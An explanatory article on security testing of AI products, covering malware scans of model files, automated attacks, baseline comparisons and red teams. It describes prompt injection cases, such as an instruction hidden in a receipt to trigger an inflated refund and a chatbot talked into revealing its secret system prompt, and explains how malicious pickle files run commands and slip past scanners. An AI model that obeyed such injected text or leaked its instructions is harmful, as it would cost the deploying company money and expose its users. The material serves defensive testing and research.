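# Security testing of AI systems: file scans, dynamic scans, baselines and red teams

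## The parts of an AI product and the four kinds of test

Security testing of AI systems means looking for weaknesses in a product built around an AI model before an attacker finds them. An attacker might want to run malicious code on a company's computers, read other people's data, or get the product to do something its owner never intended, such as pay out money. Some testing methods come from ordinary software security, while newer ones deal with the peculiarities of large language models, which generate text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Most of the work takes one of four forms: scanning model files for malware, running automated attacks on the working system, comparing each version's results with stored results from an earlier one, and having people try to break the product.

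### The model, the system and the deployment

A hypothetical retailer wants an assistant to handle customer complaints. Its engineers download an open-weight model, which is one that its developer has published for anyone to run, and write software around it. The assistant chats with customers, reads documents they upload, such as receipts and warranty forms, and can issue refunds. One filter checks the model's input and another checks its output.

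The innermost layer is the model. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, often billions of them, and they determine its behaviour. Developers store and share the weights in a model file. Some file formats can also carry code, and many models ship with a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. On its own, the model only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot perform actions such as issuing a refund.

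The system is the software around the model that turns its replies into a product. The retailer's system includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), the uploaded documents, the refund tool and the two filters. The filters are guardrails, which are rules or programs outside the model that check its inputs, outputs or actions. The assistant also counts as an agent because it can act through a tool. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a loop in which software carries out whatever action the agent's model calls for in its output, then feeds the result back to the model as new input.

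The deployment is how the company runs all this: who can reach the assistant, what its tools are allowed to do, and how updates arrive. Suppose the retailer allows automatic refunds of up to $100 and sends anything larger to a member of staff. Raising the limit to $5,000 would change neither the weights nor the filters, so a test of the model would give the same result, but a successful attack could cost fifty times as much. Updates cause a similar problem, because the assistant that passed its tests in March may be running in June with a rewritten system prompt and a second tool.

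### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that involves all three layers. The attacker uses text to make a model follow their instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an uploaded document. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction to refund $90 in a receipt for $40. The injection has worked if the assistant pays $90.

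*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the tool to approve it, and the tool does. The post compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in, for example, a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by marking the user's entry as data, so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model can't enforce an equivalent marking, because it receives instructions and documents as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give some parts of the text priority, which helps, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw.

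The damage then depends on what the system can do. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. He also passes on the design rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Customers cannot grant themselves refunds, so an assistant built on this rule could read a receipt and recommend a refund, but would leave the payment to a member of staff or to separate software that checks the order. The retailer in the example has chosen convenience over this rule, as real companies might, so it has more to test.

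### Static and dynamic testing

*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for NIST, describes two basic approaches to ordinary software security. Static analysis examines code without running it, "in somewhat the same fashion as a human code reviewer". It can find a password that a programmer left in the code, which running the program would probably never reveal. Dynamic analysis runs the program on many test inputs and checks the outputs.

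Static and dynamic tests make up for each other's weaknesses. Almost all static tools raise some false alarms, because a suspicious line may be harmless in context. Dynamic tests raise few or none, because the tester sees the program fail. But a dynamic test covers only the inputs tried, and nobody can try every input except on the very smallest programs. Black and colleagues therefore recommend both. They also list machine-learning code among the kinds of software that need specialised testing, but do not cover that testing.

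Static analysis has trouble with language models because their behaviour lies in their weights. The code that runs a model mostly multiplies numbers, and it is the same whether or not the weights contain a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a reviewer reads a program. Black and colleagues want tests to execute at least 80% of a program's statements, but warn that even very high coverage guarantees little. Coverage is even less informative for a language model, because one harmless question may run most of the code and exercise very little of what the model has learned.

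A static scan of the model file is still worth doing because some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when loaded. NIST says scanning helps with some of these risks, but thinks that detecting a model with maliciously altered weights will require new methods.

Dynamic testing has a different difficulty, because the same input can produce different outputs. The software usually picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the effect on refusals by giving models the same harmful prompts many times, with different random seeds and temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, a single response matched the study's reference verdict 92.5% of the time across all the temperatures, so roughly one test in thirteen gave a misleading answer about whether the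 model would refuse. The match rate was 98.7% at the least random setting and 90.3% at the most random setting that the study reports. A tester needed ten responses per prompt to get agreement above 97% across temperatures.

Failures in an AI system can also be hard to recognise. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security firm NVISO, describes a chatbot whose one rule was to keep its system prompt secret. Its developers had tested it against known attacks, but two days after launch a user talked it into revealing the prompt. Nothing crashed, and the chatbot's reply was as fluent as any other. A person or program has to judge whether such a reply is a failure, and can judge wrongly. Dynamic testing is attractive in ordinary software because it raises almost no false alarms, but it loses that advantage with AI systems.

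But much of an AI product is still ordinary software, and NVISO points out that testers can check logins, rate limits and input validation in the usual way. OWASP's *AI security testing*, from a community that publishes free guidance on software security, recommends testing the checks on a tool separately from the model. The retailer could send its refund service a request for $5,000 and see whether the service rejects it. If the $100 limit is only in the system prompt, the request will go through. Some guardrails are ordinary software, while others are models themselves. A filter that blocks card numbers by pattern is easy to test, but one that uses a second language model has all the testing difficulties of the first model. NIST warns that such a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

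### Four kinds of test

The retailer's first test is a static scan, done before the model has run. The scan inspects the downloaded file without loading it, looks for code or structures that match known signs of malware, and returns a list of findings, which may be empty. An empty list means that nothing in the file matched the scanner's rules, but the weights could still contain a backdoor. Peterson (2025), in *AI Model Scanning vs. AI Red Teaming*, an article written for the security vendor TrojAI, therefore overstates the result by describing it as a definitive answer, safe or unsafe.

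Once the assistant is running, a dynamic scan can attack it. A program sends a large set of attacks, records the responses and passes them to a judge, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether each attack succeeded. The result is a score, usually broken down by type of attack. The same program can attack the bare model or the whole assistant, and the two scores may differ a lot because only the assistant has filters. OWASP advises sending attacks through the system's own interface, with the filters on and the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions that customers will get. An engineer choosing between two downloadable models might also want the bare models' scores.

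Both of these describe the product on the day of the test. A baseline is a stored set of tests, settings and results that developers compare later versions against. Similarly, after fixing a bug, programmers have long kept the test that exposed it and rerun it on every new version. A regression is a property that was satisfactory in one version and is worse in a later one. Suppose the retailer switches to a newer model, and the share of receipts that trick the assistant rises from 2% to 5%. The comparison shows the change but not its cause, and part of the difference may be chance because outputs vary from run to run.

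A red team is a group of people assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The most similar practice in ordinary security is penetration testing, which Black and colleagues describe as people using tools and their own expertise to simulate attackers. People can investigate odd behavior that no one wrote a test for. They might find that the assistant refunds the same order twice if two chats are open, or that the employee who approves large refunds does so without checking them at the end of a shift. Their findings should include the steps to reproduce each attack and a record of how often it worked, because a model may respond differently the next time.

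| Test | What it takes in | What it returns | Layer it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scan | A model file | A list of suspicious contents | Model (mainly the file) |
| Dynamic scan | A running model or system, and a set of attacks | A score and the recorded responses | Model or system |
| Baseline comparison | A new version, and the stored tests, settings and results | Differences from the earlier version | Whichever layers the stored tests cover |
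| Red team | Access to the product, a goal and some time | Findings, with steps to reproduce them | Any of the three |

The four kinds of test above are grouped by method for convenience, and they overlap. Testers can add a red team's discovery to the next dynamic scan, and a dynamic scan with saved settings and results can serve as a baseline. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) groups tests by what they examine, into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. The retailer's file scan would fall under model evaluation, a test of its filters under implementation, an attack on the refund server under infrastructure, and the case of the tired employee under runtime behaviour.

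OWASP also uses "red teaming" for all of this testing, including the automated kind, so a company that says it red-teamed its product may not mean that a group of people attacked it. OWASP has also used more than one scheme. Its *AI Testing Guide* (2025) has application, model, infrastructure and data layers, while a later manual on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page has eight phases.

### Error rates and attack success

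Two rates describe the mistakes of a test that sorts harmful items from harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the test flags. If a scanner flags 30 of 1,000 clean model files, its false positive rate is 3%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the test fails to flag. If the same scanner fails to flag 4 of 50 malicious files, its false negative rate is 8%.

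The detection rate is a share of the malicious files, while the false-alarm rate is a share of the clean ones, so the mix of files matters as much as either rate. Suppose a public collection had 100,000 clean files and 100 malicious ones. With a 92% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, the scanner would catch 92 malicious files, miss eight and raise 3,000 false alarms. About 97% of its warnings would be wrong.

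For attacks on a running product the usual measure is the attack success rate, where an attempt is one attack sent to the system together with the system's response:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If 6 of 200 attempts succeed, the success rate is 3%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

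The success rate depends heavily on which attempts are counted and how success is defined. Contestants could see how an agent responded before asking for a verdict, and they asked for one on only 67,634 attempts. Dividing by that number would give a success rate of 12.8%. In most scenarios, success required the agent to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that did not reveal it. Dziemian and colleagues would have counted more successes if the action alone had been enough.

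An attack success rate also isn't the same as an attacker's chance of getting through, because attackers can try again. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this on an agent running an older Claude model, from October 2024. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. The average success rate was 57% with one try at each attack and 80% with 25. Retrying can make a much larger difference for an attack that rarely works. One that succeeds on 5% of tries has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25, if the tries are independent (1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72). Anyone who can open new chats with the retailer's assistant for free can make those 25 tries. A cap on chats per account would reduce the number of tries without changing the model's attack success rate.

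## How a static scan looks for malware in a model file

The retailer's engineers have downloaded a model for their assistant but have not loaded it yet. They should scan the file now, because a malicious model file can do damage while it loads, before the model reads any customer messages.

### Why loading a model can run code

In a computer's memory, a model is a structure of weights, layers and settings. To share it, a developer converts the structure into a sequence of bytes, and the user's computer rebuilds the structure from those bytes. Some file formats only list the data and leave the rebuilding to software the user has already installed. Others contain instructions that the user's computer follows to rebuild the structure.

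PyTorch, the most popular library for building models, has long relied on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions, including one that calls a function chosen by whoever writes the file. An attacker can choose a function that runs operating-system commands with all the permissions of the person loading the model. Recent versions of PyTorch refuse most functions by default. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious pickle models that researchers found on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Some stole login credentials, and others opened a connection through which the attacker could control the machine.

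Someone who loads a model containing malware may notice nothing, because the model can still work normally. In *ModelScan*, a walk-through for the security training organisation SANS, McRee (2025) added a command to a sentiment classification model. Loading the altered model printed his Google Cloud credentials, and the model then classified text as usual.

### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only weights. A Safetensors file starts with a list of the name, dimensions and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading the file means copying those numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Hugging Face says that independent auditors, including the security firm Trail of Bits, have examined the format.

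GGUF, released in 2023, is a data format designed for loading and running language models quickly. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and settings, and often its chat template. Data formats are much safer than pickle, but a malformed file could still exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

Weights are useless without code that combines them. The user's installed library already has that code for common types of model, but the developer of a new type may publish it as Python files next to the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that Hugging Face's loading library runs these files if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The files then have the same permissions as any other Python program on the machine. A repository, the folder of everything a developer has published for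 one model, could therefore contain a harmless Safetensors file and a malicious Python file, and a scan of only the weights would miss the malware.

Some formats look like data but can behave like code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined Keras and Skops, two Python libraries that describe a model in JSON, a plain-text data format. The description can name Python functions, which the library looks up and uses to rebuild the model, so safety depends on how strictly the library checks those names. The researchers found gaps in both libraries' checks, which the developers have since fixed. Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

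### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle is a small program, and Python runs it on an interpreter called the pickle machine. Each instruction takes the items it needs from a pile called the stack and leaves its result there. The simplified example below rebuilds a dictionary, a set of labelled values, whose only entry is a weight of 0.5 labelled "bias". `OrderedDict` is a Python dictionary that keeps its entries in order, and PyTorch files often use one to hold a model's weights.

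| Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` collections OrderedDict | Imports `OrderedDict` from Python's `collections` module | `OrderedDict` |
| `EMPTY_TUPLE` | Adds an empty set of arguments | `OrderedDict`, no arguments |
| `REDUCE` | Calls `OrderedDict` with those arguments | An empty dictionary |
| Two instructions that add values | Adds the label and the number | The dictionary, "bias", 0.5 |
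| `SETITEM` | Stores the number in the dictionary under its label | The dictionary with one entry |
| `STOP` | Returns the finished dictionary to Python | Empty |

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the instructions that matter for security into three groups, and the example has one of each. `GLOBAL` imports a function, `REDUCE` calls it and `SETITEM` alters an existing object. (`OrderedDict` is strictly a class, a template for making objects, but pickle imports and calls classes in much the same way as functions.) Most other instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to the stack.

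A malicious pickle needs only these same operations. It can import a function that runs commands and call it with a command as the argument. It can also do harm by altering an object outside the model. Qin and colleagues point out that a pickle can import an object from the surrounding Python program and change it, which may affect what the program does later.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle can only refer to functions that Python can import on the user's computer, and cannot contain new ones. An attacker can still put code in the pickle as text and run it with a built-in Python function such as `eval`. But the restriction helps the defender, because a harmful pickle normally has to import something that makes the harm possible, and the import leaves a trace in the file.

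A scanner has to judge a file by which functions it uses, because ordinary models also need to import and call functions. Kellas and colleagues describe how a library's programmer can attach a method called `__reduce__` to a type of object. The method specifies a function for Python to call when it rebuilds the object, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file. In their example, the function reads a model's weights from a separate file. Ordinary models also use the altering instructions to fill lists and dictionaries.

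### From file to verdict

A scanner has to find the pickle in a model file before it can read it. PyTorch's usual format today is a ZIP archive in which the pickle is called `data.pkl` and the weights sit in separate files. The PyPI page for *Fickling*, Trail of Bits' scanner, lists eight layouts for PyTorch files, including TAR archives and several pickles stacked in one file. The file extension alone doesn't reliably identify the contents. *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, documentation from the security company JFrog, describes identifying a file's type by both its extension and its opening bytes. The scanner also has to open the same parts of the file as the loading library would, or the library may run instructions that the scanner never read.

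The scanner then reads the instructions without running them. Python's built-in `pickletools` module can do this, and Hugging Face uses it for its own scan. The name of the imported function directly follows a `GLOBAL` instruction, so the scanner can record it. The newer `STACK_GLOBAL` instruction takes the name from the stack, so the scanner has to track the text that earlier instructions left there.

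Fickling simulates the whole pickle machine, using symbols in place of real objects, and translates the pickle into readable Python. An engineer can then see the functions the pickle would call, without running any of them, and the arguments it would pass.

The scanner then lists everything the pickle would import. For a typical PyTorch model, the list is short. It might include `OrderedDict`, a PyTorch function that rebuilds a table of weights, and the type of number the table holds. The scanner compares each entry with its stored list of functions and reports the result.

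PyPI's page for the open-source scanner PickleScan, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows an example of such a report. PickleScan opens the archive of a demonstration model called "totally-harmless-model", finds `data.pkl`, and reports that the pickle imports `eval`. The summary counts one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous import. The import alone was enough for the verdict, so PickleScan did not need to find out what code `eval` would have run.

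ModelScan, another open-source scanner, ranks its findings as critical, high, medium or low. When McRee scanned his sentiment model before altering it, ModelScan reported "No issues found". After he added the command, it gave a critical rating to the function that runs commands.

A scan can also end without a verdict. Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the documentation from the company that made the tool, lists the numeric codes with which it reports the outcome to other software:

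- 0: the scan finished and found nothing
- 1: the scan finished and found a problem
- 2: the scan failed
- 3: there were no files of a supported type
- 4: the user typed an invalid command.

If the retailer's automatic scanning software blocked a model only when ModelScan returned 1, it would accept files that ModelScan had failed to read or did not support. A safer rule is to accept a file only when ModelScan returns 0.

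The same general method works for other formats, although the scanner looks for different things. ModelScan also reads files from Keras and Google's TensorFlow library. Its documentation describes a model with two TensorFlow operations that read and write files, which an attacker could use to copy a user's Amazon cloud credentials. Protect AI advises asking the model's developer what the operations are for, and in this case advises against using the model.

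### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A scanner's mistakes depend largely on whether it uses a list of forbidden functions or a list of permitted ones. ModelScan flags a pickle that imports any function on its forbidden list. Fickling has a list of permitted functions for machine-learning files and flags everything else. PickleScan uses both a block-list and an allow-list, according to its notes for contributors, and gives a function on neither list an intermediate grade, "suspicious".

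Suppose the retailer's downloaded model imports `rebuild_vocabulary`, an invented function from a small text-processing library. The function is harmless and turns a list of words into a lookup table. None of the three scanners lists it because the library is obscure.

| Function that the pickle imports | ModelScan | Fickling | PickleScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| `OrderedDict`, which many models need | Passes | Passes | Innocuous |
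| `rebuild_vocabulary`, harmless and unlisted | Passes | Flags | Suspicious |
| An unlisted function that deletes files | Passes | Flags | Suspicious |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | Flags | Flags | Dangerous |

ModelScan correctly passes `rebuild_vocabulary`, but only because it passes every function that isn't explicitly forbidden. It would pass the file-deleting function for the same reason, which is a false negative. Fickling catches the file-deleting function but also raises a false alarm about `rebuild_vocabulary`. PickleScan labels both functions "suspicious" and leaves the user to find out which is harmless. The label fairly reflects what is on PickleScan's lists, but a user in a hurry may read it as a pass, and a cautious one may reject a good model.

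Trail of Bits explains in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* why it chose a permitted list. A complete forbidden list would have to cover the dangerous functions in virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. Harmless models, by contrast, are rather alike. When the firm examined pickle files from the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, most of them used the same few imports. It built its permitted list from 3,000 such files, admitting a function only if it cannot:

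- run code or cause code to run
- read or change the attributes of an object
- import other Python objects or get hold of ones already loaded
- start another round of loading, such as a pickle inside the pickle.

A scanner that relies on a block-list can miss dangerous functions that its maintainers have not yet added. When someone reports such a function, according to PickleScan's contributor notes, contributors should create a sample file that uses it, write a test that fails on the sample, and then add a block-list entry that makes the test pass. Users' scanners keep missing the function until they receive the new entry. An unchanged file that passed last month may therefore fail today, so a recent scan result is more reliable than an old one.

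A permitted list also needs upkeep, mostly by users with unusual models. Fickling lets them add functions to the list, and its documentation warns them to make sure that each addition is safe. The retailer's engineers could read the source code of `rebuild_vocabulary` in a few minutes, but a function that calls a dozen others would be harder to check. After enough false alarms, some users will probably approve functions without reading them, and the list will then protect them less than it appears to.

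Some functions fit neither list well. Python's `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. Qin and colleagues note that some YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use it to rebuild one of their components. But `getattr` can also give a pickle access to functions that the pickle never imports by name. A scanner that forbids `getattr` will flag those harmless YOLO models, while one that leaves it off the forbidden list will miss some attacks. A permitted list that follows Trail of Bits' rules must exclude `getattr` because it reads objects' attributes, so a scanner using that list will also reject the YOLO models.

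No list can settle a case like that, because the danger depends on what the pickle does with the function. Fickling's more general analysis checks how the pickle uses it. In an example from its documentation, Fickling reports a call to `eval` as "almost certainly evidence of a malicious pickle file" and adds that the pickle never uses the result. An unused result is a useful clue because a harmless file normally calls a function to use what it returns.

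The scanners can also differ in how often they reach a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a set of synthetic files. ModelScan raised no false alarms but left many files undecided, while Fickling flagged every harmless control file it judged.

### Scanning on Hugging Face

Most people who download a model rely on the site that hosts it to scan for malware. Digregorio and colleagues compared five of the most widely used model-sharing sites and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. The other four were Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub. Kaggle isolates the online notebooks in which many users run its models, but that doesn't protect someone who downloads a file.

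According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time a developer uploads a change. ClamAV detects many kinds of ordinary malware but not pickle exploits. For those, Hugging Face extracts the list of imports from each pickle, shows it beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. It originally used its own program for this, and later worked with the PickleScan project and contributed to its code. Hugging Face also scans for passwords and access keys that developers have published by accident.

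Several outside companies add their own scans. Hugging Face's documentation menu in July 2026 listed two partners:

- Protect AI, now part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, runs a commercial scanner called Guardian. It covers pickle, Keras and other formats, and also draws on reports from researchers who earn bounties for finding flaws.
- JFrog tries to reduce false alarms by examining any code it finds in a model. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page gives the reason, which is that code inside a model file is not always malicious.

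VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many security tools, announced in October 2025 that its results now appear on Hugging Face file pages beside those of the other scanners. Cisco has also announced that its Foundation AI team will scan every public file uploaded to the site.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These figures count warnings, which a suspicious import or harmless custom code can trigger, so they do not show how many of the models were malicious.

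Hugging Face shows users the scan result as a label such as "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". Its pages on malware and pickle scanning do not define these labels, but the site grades each import in a pickle as innocuous, suspicious or dangerous and records the most severe grade for the file. "Caution" on a pickle therefore most likely means that the file imports something on neither of PickleScan's lists, such as `rebuild_vocabulary`.

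Hugging Face often labels files "caution". Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 pickle-based files that had a Hugging Face scan result, all from popular, recently created repositories. Of these, 5,840 were labelled safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe. A user who refused every "caution" file would lose a third of the files, many of them probably harmless. Kellas and colleagues describe a model that picks out names in English text and has more than a million downloads. Hugging Face highlighted some of its imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to review its operations and then read the source code of the library behind it.

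"Unsafe" is a stronger warning, but it doesn't prove that a file is malicious. When scanners disagree, Hugging Face shows the most severe label. Digregorio and colleagues found this by uploading test files in 2025, before VirusTotal's results appeared on the site. Under this rule, one good scanner can catch malware that the others miss, but one false alarm is also enough to get a file labeled "unsafe". In their tests, this happened to harmless Keras models with a small custom function. JFrog tells its customers that a "Dangerous" mark on Hugging Face is not the same as a finding that a model is malicious. JFrog and Hugging Face may each flag models that the other doesn't.

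"Safe" is the label most likely to mislead. Digregorio and colleagues saw it on malicious test files in a format that none of the site's scanners supported. The site had derived the label from results such as "No issue" from one scanner and "not a model" from another. A user can take "safe" to mean that no scanner flagged the file, but it is worth checking whether any of them could read the format. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

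A file may also have no label because it is waiting for a scan, the scan is still running, or the scan failed. Hugging Face says scanning can take a few minutes, so a user who finds a new file without a label can check back later. If Hugging Face finds an unsafe file, it warns visitors to the repository and advises the owner to remove the file.

### Scanning the retailer's model

Suppose the repository of the retailer's chosen model holds the same weights in a Safetensors file labelled "safe" and an older pickle labelled "caution" because it imports `rebuild_vocabulary`. Kellas and colleagues note that developers often keep the pickle when they convert a model to Safetensors. The engineers can load the Safetensors copy and delete the pickle so nobody loads it by mistake. They should also leave `trust_remote_code` off unless the model needs it and someone has read the Python files it would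 run.

If the pickle were the only copy of the model, a team would need to do more checks. They could scan it with all three tools, and would probably get a pass from ModelScan, a flag from Fickling and "suspicious" from PickleScan. The results would differ because of a single function, `rebuild_vocabulary`, so the team could investigate that function rather than take a majority vote. They could read its source code, use Fickling's translation to check what arguments the pickle passes to it, and ask the model's developer about anything that looked odd.

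Protect AI recommends scanning again after any training and once more just before deployment. The retailer may train the model on its past complaints, which produces a new file, and an intruder could replace that file in storage.

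## Scanner errors, and the loaders and signatures that reduce reliance on scanners

Researchers have measured how often open-source scanners flag harmless models and miss malicious ones, and the results are a good reason not to rely on scanning alone. Some loading programs refuse to run unexpected functions, whether or not a scanner has flagged the file. A digital signature can reveal that someone has changed a file since it was published.

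### False alarms

Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling in 2026, and then built their own scanner, DITTO. They began with 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based files. The 9,544 files included some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

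To measure false alarms, the researchers needed files they knew were harmless. They took 685 pickle-based files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and the 21 files in their collection that Hugging Face labelled "unsafe". They inspected the instructions in all 706 files and found nothing malicious, so every "unsafe" label in the collection was a false alarm. Most of the 21 files were YOLO image models that use `getattr` for an ordinary purpose.

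PickleScan could scan 697 of the 706 harmless files and flagged 177 of those, a false positive rate of 25.4%. Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it scanned. Qin and colleagues attribute this to its default list of permitted functions, which includes only a few Python built-ins. They do not seem to have used Trail of Bits' longer list for machine-learning files, which would probably have led to fewer false positives. ModelScan flagged only 4.2% of the harmless files it scanned, but it failed to scan about 30% of the whole test set.

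These rates would differ for another set of files. The 21 "unsafe" files were in the set because a scanner had already flagged them, and without them PickleScan's rate drops to about 23%. The count also seems to include files that PickleScan gave its middle grade, "suspicious", since the researchers credit it with catching two malicious files because of an import it did not recognise. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, ran PickleScan on two other collections. It flagged about 7% of the harmless files in one and all of them in the other. The false alarm rate depends heavily on which libraries produced the files, so a company that works with YOLO models should expect more false alarms than one that uses only standard language models.

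A scanner's results can depend as much on how researchers run it as on the files. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 16 of 252 harmless models. Ohayon and colleagues tested it on nearly the same collection and report that it passed none of them. A gap that large suggests that the two teams ran the tool or counted its output differently.

### False alarms when malware is rare

Suppose a company scans 10,000 pickle files, of which 10 are malicious, and its scanner catches all 10. With a false positive rate of 25.4%, the scanner also flags about 2,537 of the 9,990 harmless files, so only one warning in 255 is for a malicious file. With a false positive rate of 0.7%, the rate DITTO achieved in its own test, the scanner raises about 70 false alarms, and one warning in eight is for a malicious file.

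If each warning takes an engineer 15 minutes to investigate, the first scanner creates about 640 hours of work and the second creates 20. An engineer using the first scanner also has roughly a two-in-three chance of finding no malware in the first 100 warnings.

The figure of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face. This suggests that malicious models are rare on a site with millions of models, but the count leaves out any that the researchers missed.

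### Malicious files that scanners miss

Because some scans end without a verdict, Qin and colleagues also report each scanner's coverage:

scanning coverage = files successfully scanned ÷ all files

They calculate the two error rates only on the files that a scanner managed to scan. The table shows their results on PickleBench, a benchmark they built from 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Scanning coverage | False positive rate | False negative rate | Seconds per file |
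|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

PickleScan's false negative rate of 0% leaves out seven of the benchmark's 92 malicious files, which it could not scan. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe. These were 8.4% of the malicious files it scanned, so it must have scanned about 83 and failed to scan the other nine. A company that used ModelScan and let unscanned files through would have admitted 16 of the 92, or 17%, about twice the published rate.

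One cause of false negatives is an incomplete list of forbidden functions. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious models, it missed nine, five of which used functions not on its list. Another cause is that a scanner may read a file differently from the program that loads it.

ReversingLabs (2025), a security company, announced on 6 February that it had found two malicious models on Hugging Face and named the technique "nullifAI". Both models were PyTorch files whose malware connected to a fixed internet address. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, PickleScan did not flag them. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs explained that PickleScan checked whether a pickle was valid before scanning it for dangerous functions. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, without checking the file first, so a damaged file can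 do harm before Python reaches the damage.

ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January. CNCF's *nullifAI*, a short incident record from an open-source software foundation, says Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. PickleScan's developers also improved its handling of damaged files. Zanki thought the models looked more like a test of a method than a real attack, and neither account mentions a victim. But anyone could have downloaded the models from the public site, and the scanner had given no warning.

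### Judging how a file uses a function

The three older scanners classify a function mainly by its name, which causes most of their false alarms. DITTO instead examines what the file does with each function.

DITTO first passes the file to the library that would normally load it, such as PyTorch. The library finds the pickle as usual, which avoids the disagreement between scanner and loader, provided that the user has chosen the right library. DITTO takes over just before the pickle would run and carries out the routine instructions itself. When an instruction would import, call or alter something that might be dangerous, DITTO instead puts a placeholder on the stack and records the placeholder's origin and any later instructions that use it. Programmers call this symbolic tracing.

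For the retailer's pickle, DITTO would create one placeholder for `rebuild_vocabulary` and another for the result of calling it on a list of words, without running the function. It would then record that the pickle stores the second placeholder in the model. If the pickle called a file-deleting function instead, DITTO would not run that either, and the record would look very different, with a call on a folder name and no use of the result.

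A complete record is often too long to be useful, averaging 2,995 steps in PickleBench. DITTO therefore keeps only the steps that might be dangerous and everything they depend on, which reduces the average to 404 steps. For one malicious model from Hugging Face, it reduced 258 steps to two, the import of `eval` and a call to it on a string of code.

Finally, a language model reads the remaining steps. It describes how the file uses each function, rates the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious", and gives its reasons. Qin and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, and ran the test three times because the model's answers can vary. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files every time and raised an average of seven false alarms on the 959 harmless ones. When the researchers gave the language model the complete records instead of only the remaining steps, false alarms rose to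 50.

The researchers also read all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In seven cases, the language model's explanation described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious". An engineer who read the explanation could clear those files quickly. In the other 13, the record lacked enough information to show the file was harmless.

Qin and colleagues built both DITTO and the benchmark, so the comparison probably favours DITTO. They took 715 of the benchmark's 1,051 files from the tests that had exposed the older scanners' weaknesses, and created nine of the malicious files specifically to demonstrate those weaknesses. The benchmark also has only 92 malicious files. Even if these were a random sample of all malicious pickles, a scanner that misses 3% of such pickles would have about a 6% chance of catching all 92.

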